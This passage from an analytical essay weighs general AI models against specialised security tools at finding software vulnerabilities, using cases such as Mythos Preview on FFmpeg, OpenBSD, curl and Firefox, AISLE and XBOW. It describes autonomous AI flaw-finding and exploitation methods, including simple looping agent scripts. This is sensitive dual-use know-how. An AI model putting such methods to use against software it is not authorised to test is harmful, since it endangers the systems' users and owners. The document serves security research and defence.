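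His claim that people would already have done anything feasible has fared worse. Finalists from the AI Cyber Challenge kept using their systems after it ended, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists a 25-year-old memory error in OpenSSL that came to light when the team repaired broken fuzzing targets. Fuzzing, the older method, could apparently have caught this error at any time if someone had maintained the targets.

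Somebody has to write the fuzzing targets, pay for the computers and sort through the reports, and much open-source software depends on volunteers. A valuable method can therefore go unused after it becomes available, contrary to the sceptic's assumption and a similar one in Christiano's argument for gradual progress. A general model can take over some of the work. Kilian and Ingram say that Google showed in 2023 how AI models could write and improve fuzzing targets for OSS-Fuzz, which then reached more code and found new vulnerabilities.

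The code-graph method from the 2014 paper has had a similar history. It became the basis of a static analyser called Joern. In TechInformed, Sam Pizzey of the security company Intruder describes an experiment in which Joern picked out suspicious pieces of code and a language model decided which of them mattered and tried to exploit them. His team wrote broad rules for Joern because the model could throw out the false alarms. They ran the system on the 200 most popular plugins for WordPress, software that runs websites. Without human intervention, it found and exploited a serious flaw in a plugin with more than 300,000 users. The flaw took several steps to exploit, so a traditional scanner would have been less likely to find it. Another researcher had discovered it independently, which confirms that it was real but also shows that people could find it.

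### From fuzzer to general model

Pizzey's system is hard to classify. Joern is a specialised tool, the language model is general, and neither would have done the whole job alone. Most of the systems in the dispute fall somewhere between the two extremes:

| Type of system | What people built or trained for security | What is general | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Search method and crash checks | Nothing that understands code | AFL |
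| Small security-trained model | The model's last stage of training | Usually the model it started from | Team Atlanta's version of Llama |
| Harness around a general model | The software that divides up and checks the work | The model itself | The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori |
| Cyber-tuned model | Some extra training, or permission to do security work that the ordinary version refuses | Almost everything the model learned | A leading model that its developer offers to approved security teams |
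| Plain general model | A short instruction | The model and its ordinary coding tools | A coding agent that someone asks to look for flaws |

The order runs roughly from most to least specialised, because specialisation can be in the model or in the software around it. A cyber-tuned model has more security training than the general model inside Theori's system, but Theori's system includes far more software for finding flaws. Running the cyber-tuned model inside that software would produce a system more specialised than either.

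A plain general model with access to a computer, as in the bottom row, can download AFL, write a fuzzing target and run it. It is then using a specialised tool, but nobody built a specialised system for it. The software running at that moment might differ little from the software in a finalist's system, such as Trail of Bits'. But Trail of Bits' engineers decided beforehand when to fuzz and when to ask a model, while the general model decides as it goes along.

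A practical way to judge how specialised a system is is to imagine it without a general model. AFL would be unaffected. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug would lose some of its starting inputs and all of its patching, but its fuzzers would still find flaws. Theori's system would lose most of what made it distinctive. On this test, specialisation is a matter of degree, as generality is in Garfinkel's view, and this fits the record better than a strict division into "specialised" and "general" systems.

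By 2025 most of the best-known automated systems for finding flaws would not have counted as purely specialised tools under this test. All seven finalists used general models. So did the company XBOW, whose system reached the top of a US leaderboard for reporting vulnerabilities, and Google's Big Sleep project, which found dozens of flaws in open-source software. Theori has since turned its work into a product called Xint. Leano, who writes for Xint, says that the company relies on outside providers for its models and that general models have made finding bugs nearly a commodity. He says customers pay Xint for the work around it, such as confirming that a flaw is real, testing live systems safely and helping with repairs. A vendor has an obvious reason to stress whatever its rivals lack, but not to play down its original speciality, so his remark about finding bugs is the more credible one.

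This changes the order of events in the standard reply. Fuzzers and Mayhem did come before capable general models, but Trail of Bits' 2025 system could not have, because it calls those models thousands of times a day. The second generation of specialised tools arrived because general models had become good enough to build on, so a world that gets used to these tools is already getting used to general models.

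"Overtaking" is also ambiguous when the specialised system is a general model inside a harness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model finds 20 flaws in some collection of software when it works alone, and 30 inside a good harness. Six months later its maker releases a new model that finds 35 alone, overtaking the old specialised system. But the harness's owner can switch to the new model the same day. If the combination then finds 50 flaws, the specialised system is ahead again. If it finds 36, the harness now adds very little.

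The original question, whether a general system would soon outdo specialised tools, therefore has to be split in two. The first question is how much a harness or extra security training adds to a general model at a given time, and whether that advantage shrinks as models improve. The second is how long a new general model, with little help, takes to match what the previous one could do with the best help available. The original question still makes sense for tools that contain no general model, such as AFL, but few people would now enter AFL by itself in a contest like DARPA's.

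## Why a general system might overtake a specialised one

In the 2000s, professional exploit writers had to learn a surprising amount about fonts. Font-handling code is complicated and attackers can often feed data to it, so researchers who had already corrupted a program's memory could use that code to help them take control. Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited flaws for fifteen years, recalls this in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the essay he published with Erin Ptacek on 30 March 2026. He compares learning about fonts to the organic chemistry that medical students learn for an exam and never expect to use again.

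Finding exploits takes odd bits of knowledge, which is a good reason to expect general systems to do well at it. Researchers find serious flaws by following outside data through whatever code handles it, and seldom in obvious security code such as password storage, so they have to know a little about nearly everything. A leading general model has learned from huge amounts of source code and published descriptions of known types of flaw before anyone gives it a task. Ptacek mentions an old flaw in the web framework Ruby on Rails that let strangers run code on a server. It depended on three subtle details of the framework that nobody connected for years. He argues that a model already "understands" all three and only has to be asked. That may be too confident, since people who knew all three details had also failed to connect them.

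Programming skill also carries over to finding flaws, which largely involves reading code and working out what it can do. Developers train general models to program anyway, because customers pay for it. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as leading in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and computer use. But a model's skills don't all improve at the same rate. When Astra came out, Lee found that it scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but only 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A forecast about hacking should therefore give more weight to coding scores than to the overall average.

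Funding also favours general models. Ptacek puts the investment in training leading models at tens of billions of dollars. If the sum were $20 billion and only a thousandth of it happened to improve flaw-finding, that would be $20 million of security development that no security company had to pay for. A company selling one product would struggle to match that, which is another reason to build on a general model, as the AI Cyber Challenge finalists did, instead of training a rival.

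### The bitter lesson

The essay's forecast relies on an argument from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on how machines learn by trial and error, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power win "by a large margin". In the pattern he describes, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Someone else then overtakes them by scaling up search or learning instead. This keeps happening because computing power gets exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount.

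In 1997 the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a DARPA speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods did better than entries that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Ptacek had imagined that AI flaw-finding would need a dedicated agent with code indexers, fuzzers and other tools. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told him that he used a short script that repeatedly asked an ordinary coding agent to look for a serious flaw, starting from a different file each time. A further run checked each report. Ptacek thinks anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes, and says that almost all the flaws that came out were real. He concluded that the bitter lesson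 was about to hit software security "like a brick to the face". In a reply on jericho.blog, *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), a fellow security researcher agrees but thinks Ptacek left out another major change.

Sutton, though, was comparing methods, while the dispute about hacking is over whether a general system would beat specialised ones. The machine that beat Kasparov used a general method, but it had special hardware and played only chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a similar pattern in later chess history. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, surpassed the best engines that used handwritten rules to judge positions, and the engine Stockfish eventually replaced its own handwritten rules with a neural network. The general method won each time, but every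 winner played only board games. So even if the bitter lesson is entirely true, specialised security tools could keep their lead, provided their makers build them using search and learning.

In *A Better Lesson*, a reply written about a week after Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks links the post to a fashion for avoiding specialised structure of any kind. Sutton's own examples keep some of that structure. He says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and people had to think of that technique.

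Sutton's lesson applies to some security tools more than others. A static analyser works from rules that experts wrote, so it resembles the methods that were overtaken in Sutton's history. A fuzzer has hardly any built-in expertise and finds more flaws when it runs on more computers, so it resembles the methods that replaced them. A harness has features of both. Its fixed plan of work reflects what its engineers believed about finding flaws and may hold back a better model, but its automatic checks become more useful as computing gets cheaper and there are more attempts to check.

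The lesson is also little help in predicting when a general method will overtake a specialised one. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and Go took two decades longer than chess. The forecast that coding agents would change exploit development within months therefore rests on what such agents were already doing in early 2026. Sutton's history makes the forecast more plausible but doesn't show that the change would happen so soon.

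### What a specialist still has

Ptacek shared his forecast with veteran researchers, and none disagreed with its direction. But an old friend at a large software company expected agents to depend much more on specialised tools than Ptacek did, and thought people who could use program analysis and formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a program can do) would still lead the field. A solver can prove, within its assumptions, that no input reaches a dangerous line of code, whereas a language model that reports the same thing may have missed a path. General ability can't replace that proof, but a general agent can run the solver too, so exact checking protects a specialist's lead only if the agent can't get the tool or uses it badly.

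A general system would find it harder to learn what specialists keep private. The researcher whom Ptacek considers the smartest he knows agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in almost everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been published. A company with private records of thousands of unusual flaws could use them to train a system that no outside laboratory could copy. Ptacek replies that most exploit development isn't new science, and that the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones. He is probably right about ordinary attacks, but the exceptions matter more to anyone defending a few very hard targets.

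A specialised system may also be far cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest version of MedGemma, a medical model, and the most expensive model in its comparison. Suppose $500 buys either one run of a general flaw-finding system, which succeeds 90% of the time, or 500 runs of a small specialised one, each with a 1% chance of success. If the small system's runs are independent, at least one succeeds 99.3% of the time, which makes the small system the better buy. It loses that advantage if all 500 runs fail for the same reason.

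### Chess, StarCraft and medicine

Chess is the clearest case of a specialist that has stayed ahead. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by joining a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, so that it could explain its moves. They estimate Queen's rating at 2697, against 2201 for the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chess network alone rates 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). That is 786 points above Gemini, which would score about one point in a hundred games against it. The network has only 240 million parameters, far fewer than any leading general model. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests general models using the moves chosen by Stockfish, another chess engine, as the correct answers.

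General models have improved at chess quickly but erratically. The ratings site chessbenchllm rates Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, at 345 and Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, at about 2243, though the newer rating is based on only 13 games. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, is rated 1643, while the far more capable GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated 378 at its high setting. Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch's general index in October 2026, but its chess rating, based on only four games, is 1783, well behind several Gemini models. Chess skill has not reliably risen with general ability, and the same might be true of some kinds of hacking.

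Predicting protein structure is similar to chess in many ways. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Ordinary text contains little that would help anyone work out the shape, which is a set of positions in space. A general agent that needs a protein's structure can run AlphaFold, just as it can run Stockfish if allowed.

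A general system can also try to write a specialised program. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave leading general models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. An hour is very little time to compete with software that people have refined for years. Still, this test is closer to the security case than chess is, because a general system that can write a good fuzzer can run it instead of doing the fuzzer's work itself.

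General models have usually done better than specialised ones at working with text. In March 2023, Bloomberg announced a language model trained on roughly half financial and half general text. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier, beat Bloomberg's model on most of the financial text tests researchers used to compare them.

Medicine has been studied more, but the studies agree less. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models scored higher than specialised medical tools. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini got 97.4%, while the specialised tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate got 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was much wider on realistic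 medical conversations, where GPT got 88.0% and OpenEvidence got 62.6%.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) then found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. The physicians rated OpenEvidence above three leading general models for accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. They judged its answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the rest.

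However, OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, using questions from its own users. Its average margin for accuracy was 25 percentage points on those questions but 14 on questions from an independent benchmark. Feng and colleagues add that a rival study, which had favoured general tools, drew its questions from an organisation's use of ChatGPT. Each kind of system did best on questions from its own kind of user. A comparison of tools for finding software flaws could be skewed in the same way if all its targets came from one toolmaker's customers. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that independent evaluations are scarce and hardly anyone has measured whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

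General models more consistently outscore models with extra medical or scientific training. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models kept beating medical ones, though the medical ones did well for their size. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24 general models averaged 37.3% on a test of experimental reasoning, while four science-trained models averaged 25.0%. But the specialised models in these comparisons also tend to be smaller or older, a problem that *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out, so their lower scores don't show that the extra training was useless.

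*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of specialised training from the strength of the starting model by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. The extra training helped in nearly every case, but leading general models from OpenAI and Google still scored highest because the medical developers had started from weaker models.

Results also depend on the type of question. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma did better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but it scored 82% on treatment plans and 88% on questions that build on one another, where the best general models scored up to 96%.

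Specialised systems have stayed ahead longest where the input contains everything relevant and a computer can score unlimited practice. In chess, for example, the rules never change and an engine can practise by playing itself. General models do better where the task is hard because it requires knowledge of the world beyond the input. Finding software flaws involves both. A computer can often confirm a crash, much as it can confirm checkmate, but every program has its own rules, such as what counts as a valid font or which customer may approve a transfer. Easy scoring doesn't favour specialised systems by itself, because developers can also train general models on automatically scored tasks.

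Fuzzers and solvers will probably stay useful because, like Stockfish, they do fast, exact work that a language model does badly, and general agents will use them. General models will probably overtake systems whose main advantage is knowing about code, which seem more like Bloomberg's model.

### How quick is "quickly"?

A simple model makes the word easier to pin down. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a specialised tool leads a general system by 20 points on some test of flaw-finding. The tool gains 5 points a year and the general system gains 25. Then:

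time to parity = lead ÷ (general system's yearly gain − tool's yearly gain) = 20 ÷ (25 − 5) = 1 year

Six months after reaching parity, the general system is 10 points ahead. If the tool gained 20 points a year instead of 5, parity would take four years. A 3-point error in measuring the tool's starting lead matters less, since it would move the original parity date by only about eight weeks.

For hacking, it makes sense to say that a general system has overtaken specialised tools quickly if it does so before defenders can run those tools on their software and repair what they find. If overtaking takes a year, a bank that needs six months for this work has time to spare, but a hospital that needs three years does not.

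Measured rates of progress give a less clear answer than hypothetical ones. On chessbenchllm, the best Gemini model gained 280 points between November 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, a gap of roughly 800 points to the chess network would close in a little under three years. But only 65 of those points came after February 2026, and at that slower rate closing the gap would take about nine years. The site and Bhaskar and colleagues also use different rating scales, so neither estimate is very reliable. The rate of progress also depends on the difficulty of the task. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models went within months from barely beating that strategy game to winning more than 90% of games at its easiest setting, but they won at most 20% at the hardest.

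### When the specialised system contains the general one

The model so far treats the two competitors as separate. That suits a fuzzer. For a general model inside a harness, a better formula is:

score of combined system = score of general model + value added by the harness

The general model's progress now cancels out of the comparison, so all that matters is how much the harness adds and whether that shrinks. The following figures continue the illustration, with the general model starting at 50 points and a harness that adds 20 at first:

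| Year | General model alone | Separate specialised tool | Combined system, harness always adds 20 | Combined system, harness value halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 95 | 85 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 120 | 105 |
| 3 | 125 | 85 | 145 | 127.5 |

In the last column, the general model never overtakes the specialised system. But by year three the harness adds only 2.5 points, and few customers would pay much for it.

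The added value can also be negative. A harness that makes a strong new model follow a plan designed for a weak old one could make it perform worse. Queen is a rough parallel, except that there the general model weakens the specialised one. Its chess network is rated 2987 alone and 2697 when a language model handles the communication, so adding explanations lowered the rating by 290 points.

The formula assumes that the toolmaker can use the newest model straight away. Some can't, for instance because their customers won't let source code leave their premises, so they need an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of these score about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. At 25 points a year, a delay of six and a half months puts the toolmaker between 13 and 14 points behind. A harness that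 adds 20 points would still keep it ahead, but 10 points would be too few. Similarly, the medical models that Warner and colleagues tested improved on their starting models but still lost to the newest general ones.

If a specialised system's results jump whenever a new general model comes out, the combined version describes it. If they rise at their own pace, the system and the general model are separate competitors. To find out whether the harness is losing value, a tester could run each new model with and without it on unpublished flaws and record the difference. If the harness added 20, 19 and 21 points over three generations, that would suggest a lasting advantage, while 20, 10 and 5 would suggest that the models are learning to do the harness's work themselves.

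Both sides of that test need the same budget. If a harness makes 40 attempts, the bare model should also get 40, or the tester will credit the harness's design for gains that came from extra attempts. It would also help to test an old, unchanged harness alongside the toolmaker's latest one. If only the latest still helps, the advantage comes from engineers rebuilding the harness for every new model, and that advantage will last only as long as they can find something to add.

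The test must also be hard enough. A harness can add at most 5 points to a model that already scores 95 out of 100, even if it would add more on harder software.

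## How general models and specialised systems have compared at finding flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a general model that was unusually good at hacking. It found old flaws in heavily tested software with very little specialised help, as people who expect general systems to outperform specialised ones had predicted. Within two days, a company that sells a specialised system replied that much cheaper models could detect the same flaws. Since then, people have mostly argued about how much the model contributed and how much the software and people around it did.

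### A one-paragraph request

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

Their harness was simple. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with an input that demonstrated the problem. Each copy of the model started from a different file, and a further run checked the reports, as in the short script Carlini had described to Ptacek. In this harness, the model had first rated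 the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting.

One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a video-decoding library used by nearly every major service that handles video. Researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing such libraries. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, a change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, and every fuzzer and human reviewer then missed it for 16 years. An attacker could use it to corrupt a few bytes of memory, but Anthropic thinks it would be hard to turn that into a working exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and turned up several other important flaws.

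An older flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. For 27 years, anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over the internet's standard connection protocol could have crashed it. Anthropic found the flaw in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but that understates the cost of finding the flaw, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

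Anthropic also hired security contractors to check the model's reports by hand. In 89% of 198 reports, they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they were within one level. These figures cover only findings that Anthropic had already picked out as the most severe, and they don't measure how many flaws the model missed.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that it could later prove it already had them. Anthropic sells access to its models and had an interest in impressive results, but it could hardly have invented the flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD, which are public projects with their own maintainers.

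### Cheap models and isolated code

The reply came from AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports giving eight much cheaper models the code behind some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let a stranger take complete control of certain file servers. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Most were small or openly available, though DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is not open. Fort concludes that the "moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model".

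Fort divides the work into stages: deciding where in a large program to look, spotting what is wrong there, checking that the problem is real, repairing it and perhaps exploiting it. Mythos had chosen where to look on its own, whereas Fort gave his eight models a single function and told them that it handled login data from the network and that the sender controlled one of the lengths. Finding that function and working out those facts is a good part of the work. Fort acknowledges that his tests were narrow and did not require the models to search a whole program.

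He answers that cheap models can search all of the code. A program of 200,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, comes to two million tokens, so the smallest model could read all of it for 22 cents. Somebody would still have to give it the right context for each function, but a harness can do some of that automatically. The cost of reading is not much of an obstacle, but false alarms are a bigger one. When a reader named Chase Brower gave the smallest model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, it still reported a vulnerability.

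To his credit, Fort repeated the check with six of the models and published the results. Each model saw each version three times:

| Model | Correctly flagged the flawed version | Wrongly flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
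| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The six models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18, so a flag was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present. If the odds that a function is flawed were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a flag would raise them to 1.5 to 1,000. GPT-OSS-120b did much better, with no false alarms in three runs, but three runs are weak evidence. A model that raised false alarms half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of the same result.

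Repaired code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the flawed code, and ordinary functions would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, the false-alarm rate would have to be very low. If 10 functions out of 10,000 are flawed and a model wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 500 false reports along with the 10 real ones.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognise, even in isolation. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem in one attempt, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. But GPT-OSS-120b and many much larger models failed a beginner's exercise, a few lines of Java that look dangerous but are safe. Fort takes this as evidence that no model is best at every security task. Each test used only one piece of code, so the exact rankings mean little, but such large reversals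 make his general point believable.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), by an independent programmer on the blog I've done some things, describes a benchmark of nine flaws that Mythos had found in real software. Several models can identify all nine when told where to look and what to look for. The benchmark tests whether they can find the flaws without that help. The programmer included a flaw only if a strong model could recognise it when shown, so the perfect recognition score is partly a result of how the flaws were chosen. The score still shows that recognising these nine flaws was not the hard part.

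Some open models have since passed a more realistic test. The security researcher John McIntosh started leading models in an empty directory with only a goal, and they found a previously unknown flaw in Windows in 76 minutes, with some human help. McIntosh (2026), in *To the Frontier and Back Again*, then tried the same hunt with open-weight models on his own hardware. GLM, a Chinese model, found the flaw without help, most of the others needed a little guidance, and most built a working demonstration. McIntosh already knew there was a flaw to find, and guidance from someone who knows the answer can help a great deal. But GLM did much more than recognise a flaw in a function that someone had isolated and explained. By December 2026, finding such a flaw did not always require one of the restricted models.

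### The record on curl

AISLE's better evidence comes from real software. According to Fort, by April 2026 its system had found more than 180 vulnerabilities that each had a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, across more than 30 projects. Fifteen were in OpenSSL, including all twelve fixed in one security release. Some of these were more than 25 years old, and one had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. AISLE chose which results to advertise, but the projects' maintainers had to accept that the flaws were real.

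The most informative comparison concerns curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices, including phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is a good judge of bug reports because he has to deal with everybody's, and he sells support for curl and has no AI product to promote. Before Mythos was used on the code, curl's developers had scanned it with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

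Someone with access to Mythos then ran it on curl and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any mistakes. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was noticeably better at finding flaws than the earlier tools, and he called the excitement about it "primarily marketing".

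He was careful about the limits of this comparison. The first tools had more and easier bugs to find, so a later tool would have found fewer even if it was better. One scan of one program is also weak evidence of how Mythos would do on other programs. He thought that all modern models were good at this work and significantly better than traditional code analysers.

The code still had many flaws, however. Curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes their discovery to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. AISLE reported six of the 18, more than any other security organisation. So a specialised system rechecked code it had already examined and found several flaws that Mythos had not reported.

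The order reversed in August. Stenberg wrote on the 24th that Mythos "can't find any more" and that Codex Security listed no findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports. Within days, curl's team had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same pattern there.

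AISLE had little room to arrange the contest in its own favour, because Stenberg had published the zero result before AISLE reported its findings, and he and his colleagues decided which findings counted. But Fort's score of six to zero overstates the difference. Stenberg's words suggest that Mythos had found flaws earlier and had run out of new ones to report. A fair contest would also have given both systems the same budget, and neither Stenberg's posts nor AISLE's account shows that this happened.

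The August result is also weak evidence that specialised tools beat general models, because AISLE's system runs on general models. Fort says the company has used several families of them, including Anthropic's, and switches between them according to the task. The comparison was between two systems built on general models, one of which had much more security engineering. That extra engineering seems to have helped a good deal on heavily searched code, where the remaining flaws appear only under rare combinations of settings. The AI company Cohere bought AISLE in November, which suggests that it also saw value in the engineering.

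In October, Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced 22 more vulnerabilities in curl, one of them serious enough that the team brought the release forward by several weeks. It was only the third high-severity vulnerability since 2021. Less than two months earlier, two leading AI systems had reported nothing further, so an empty list of findings evidently means only that a particular search has stopped producing results.

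### Changing the model and keeping the harness

The curl findings come from different systems checking the same program. Organisations that changed the model but kept most of their own software help show how much a better model contributes.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. It first ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness and found an impressive number of flaws, then easily swapped in Claude Mythos Preview when it got access. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit such a flaw with enough effort, but it does not usually build an exploit to check.

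In the whole of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws:

| Source | Flaws fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos, in the main release | 271 |
| Mythos, in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the month's total. Fuzzers found only a small share, but Mozilla had been fuzzing Firefox for years and they had already found most of the flaws they could. Some of the new flaws were of a kind that fuzzers rarely catch, such as ways for one part of the browser to escape the restrictions that separate it from the rest. Fuzzers had missed one of the new flaws for years, even though a very small web page could trigger it.

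A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) wondered whether an ordinary audit would have found as many. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a partial answer from Mozilla, which said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. However, no human team could have found 271 of them so quickly.

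Mozilla attributes its success to more capable models and much better techniques for using them. Its figures do not separate the two effects, because it was improving the harness during the same months. Spending also went up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that would search their software with Mythos. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for that much searching, so Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

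XBOW, which sells automated security testing of websites and other live systems, made a more direct comparison in August 2025. It replaced the models inside its agent, a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, with OpenAI's GPT-5. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report these results:

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
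|---|---|---|
| XBOW's own benchmark, tasks passed | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other version's findings that one run recovered | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms for one type of file-access flaw | 18% | 0% |

The agent also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. XBOW (2026) later wrote that GPT-5 alone had more than doubled the agent's performance on both benchmarks and real targets. That is generous, since the benchmark pass rate rose by a factor of only about 1.4 and the gain on live targets fell short of double. The share of benchmark tasks that the agent failed did fall by more than half, from 45% to 21%. By any of these measures, changing only the model improved the agent's performance substantially.

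De Moor and Ziegler draw the opposite conclusion, that the platform made the difference. OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-5 about as good at hacking as its earlier model o3, and unable to complete any simulated network attack unaided. XBOW says its tools, teams of agents and central coordinator brought out an ability that those tests had missed. This may well be true, but OpenAI and XBOW used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much the platform added. XBOW did measure how much a better model helped.

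In 2026, the leading systems for finding flaws were general models inside security harnesses. Mozilla and XBOW both fit the combined version of the overtaking model, since each kept its harness and gained from the new general model. A very simple harness was enough to get excellent results on large programs full of undiscovered memory errors, but the more elaborate system did better on curl. Tools without a general model had fallen well behind both kinds of system, though the leading systems still used them.

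### Real flaws and false alarms

A program that reports flaws can misread correct code as flawed, or it can find a real mistake and wrongly call it a vulnerability. Different kinds of system are good at avoiding each of these errors.

Running a program under a sanitiser can usually confirm whether a reported memory error is real. When Anthropic published its report, it had not had a single false alarm of this type from FFmpeg. It had also sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by the older Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Running the code seems to matter more here than which model writes the report. When Mozilla tried using GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 to find bugs by reading code, they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla credits the later improvement to harnesses that let the model write and run tests and discard any suspected bug it can't reproduce.

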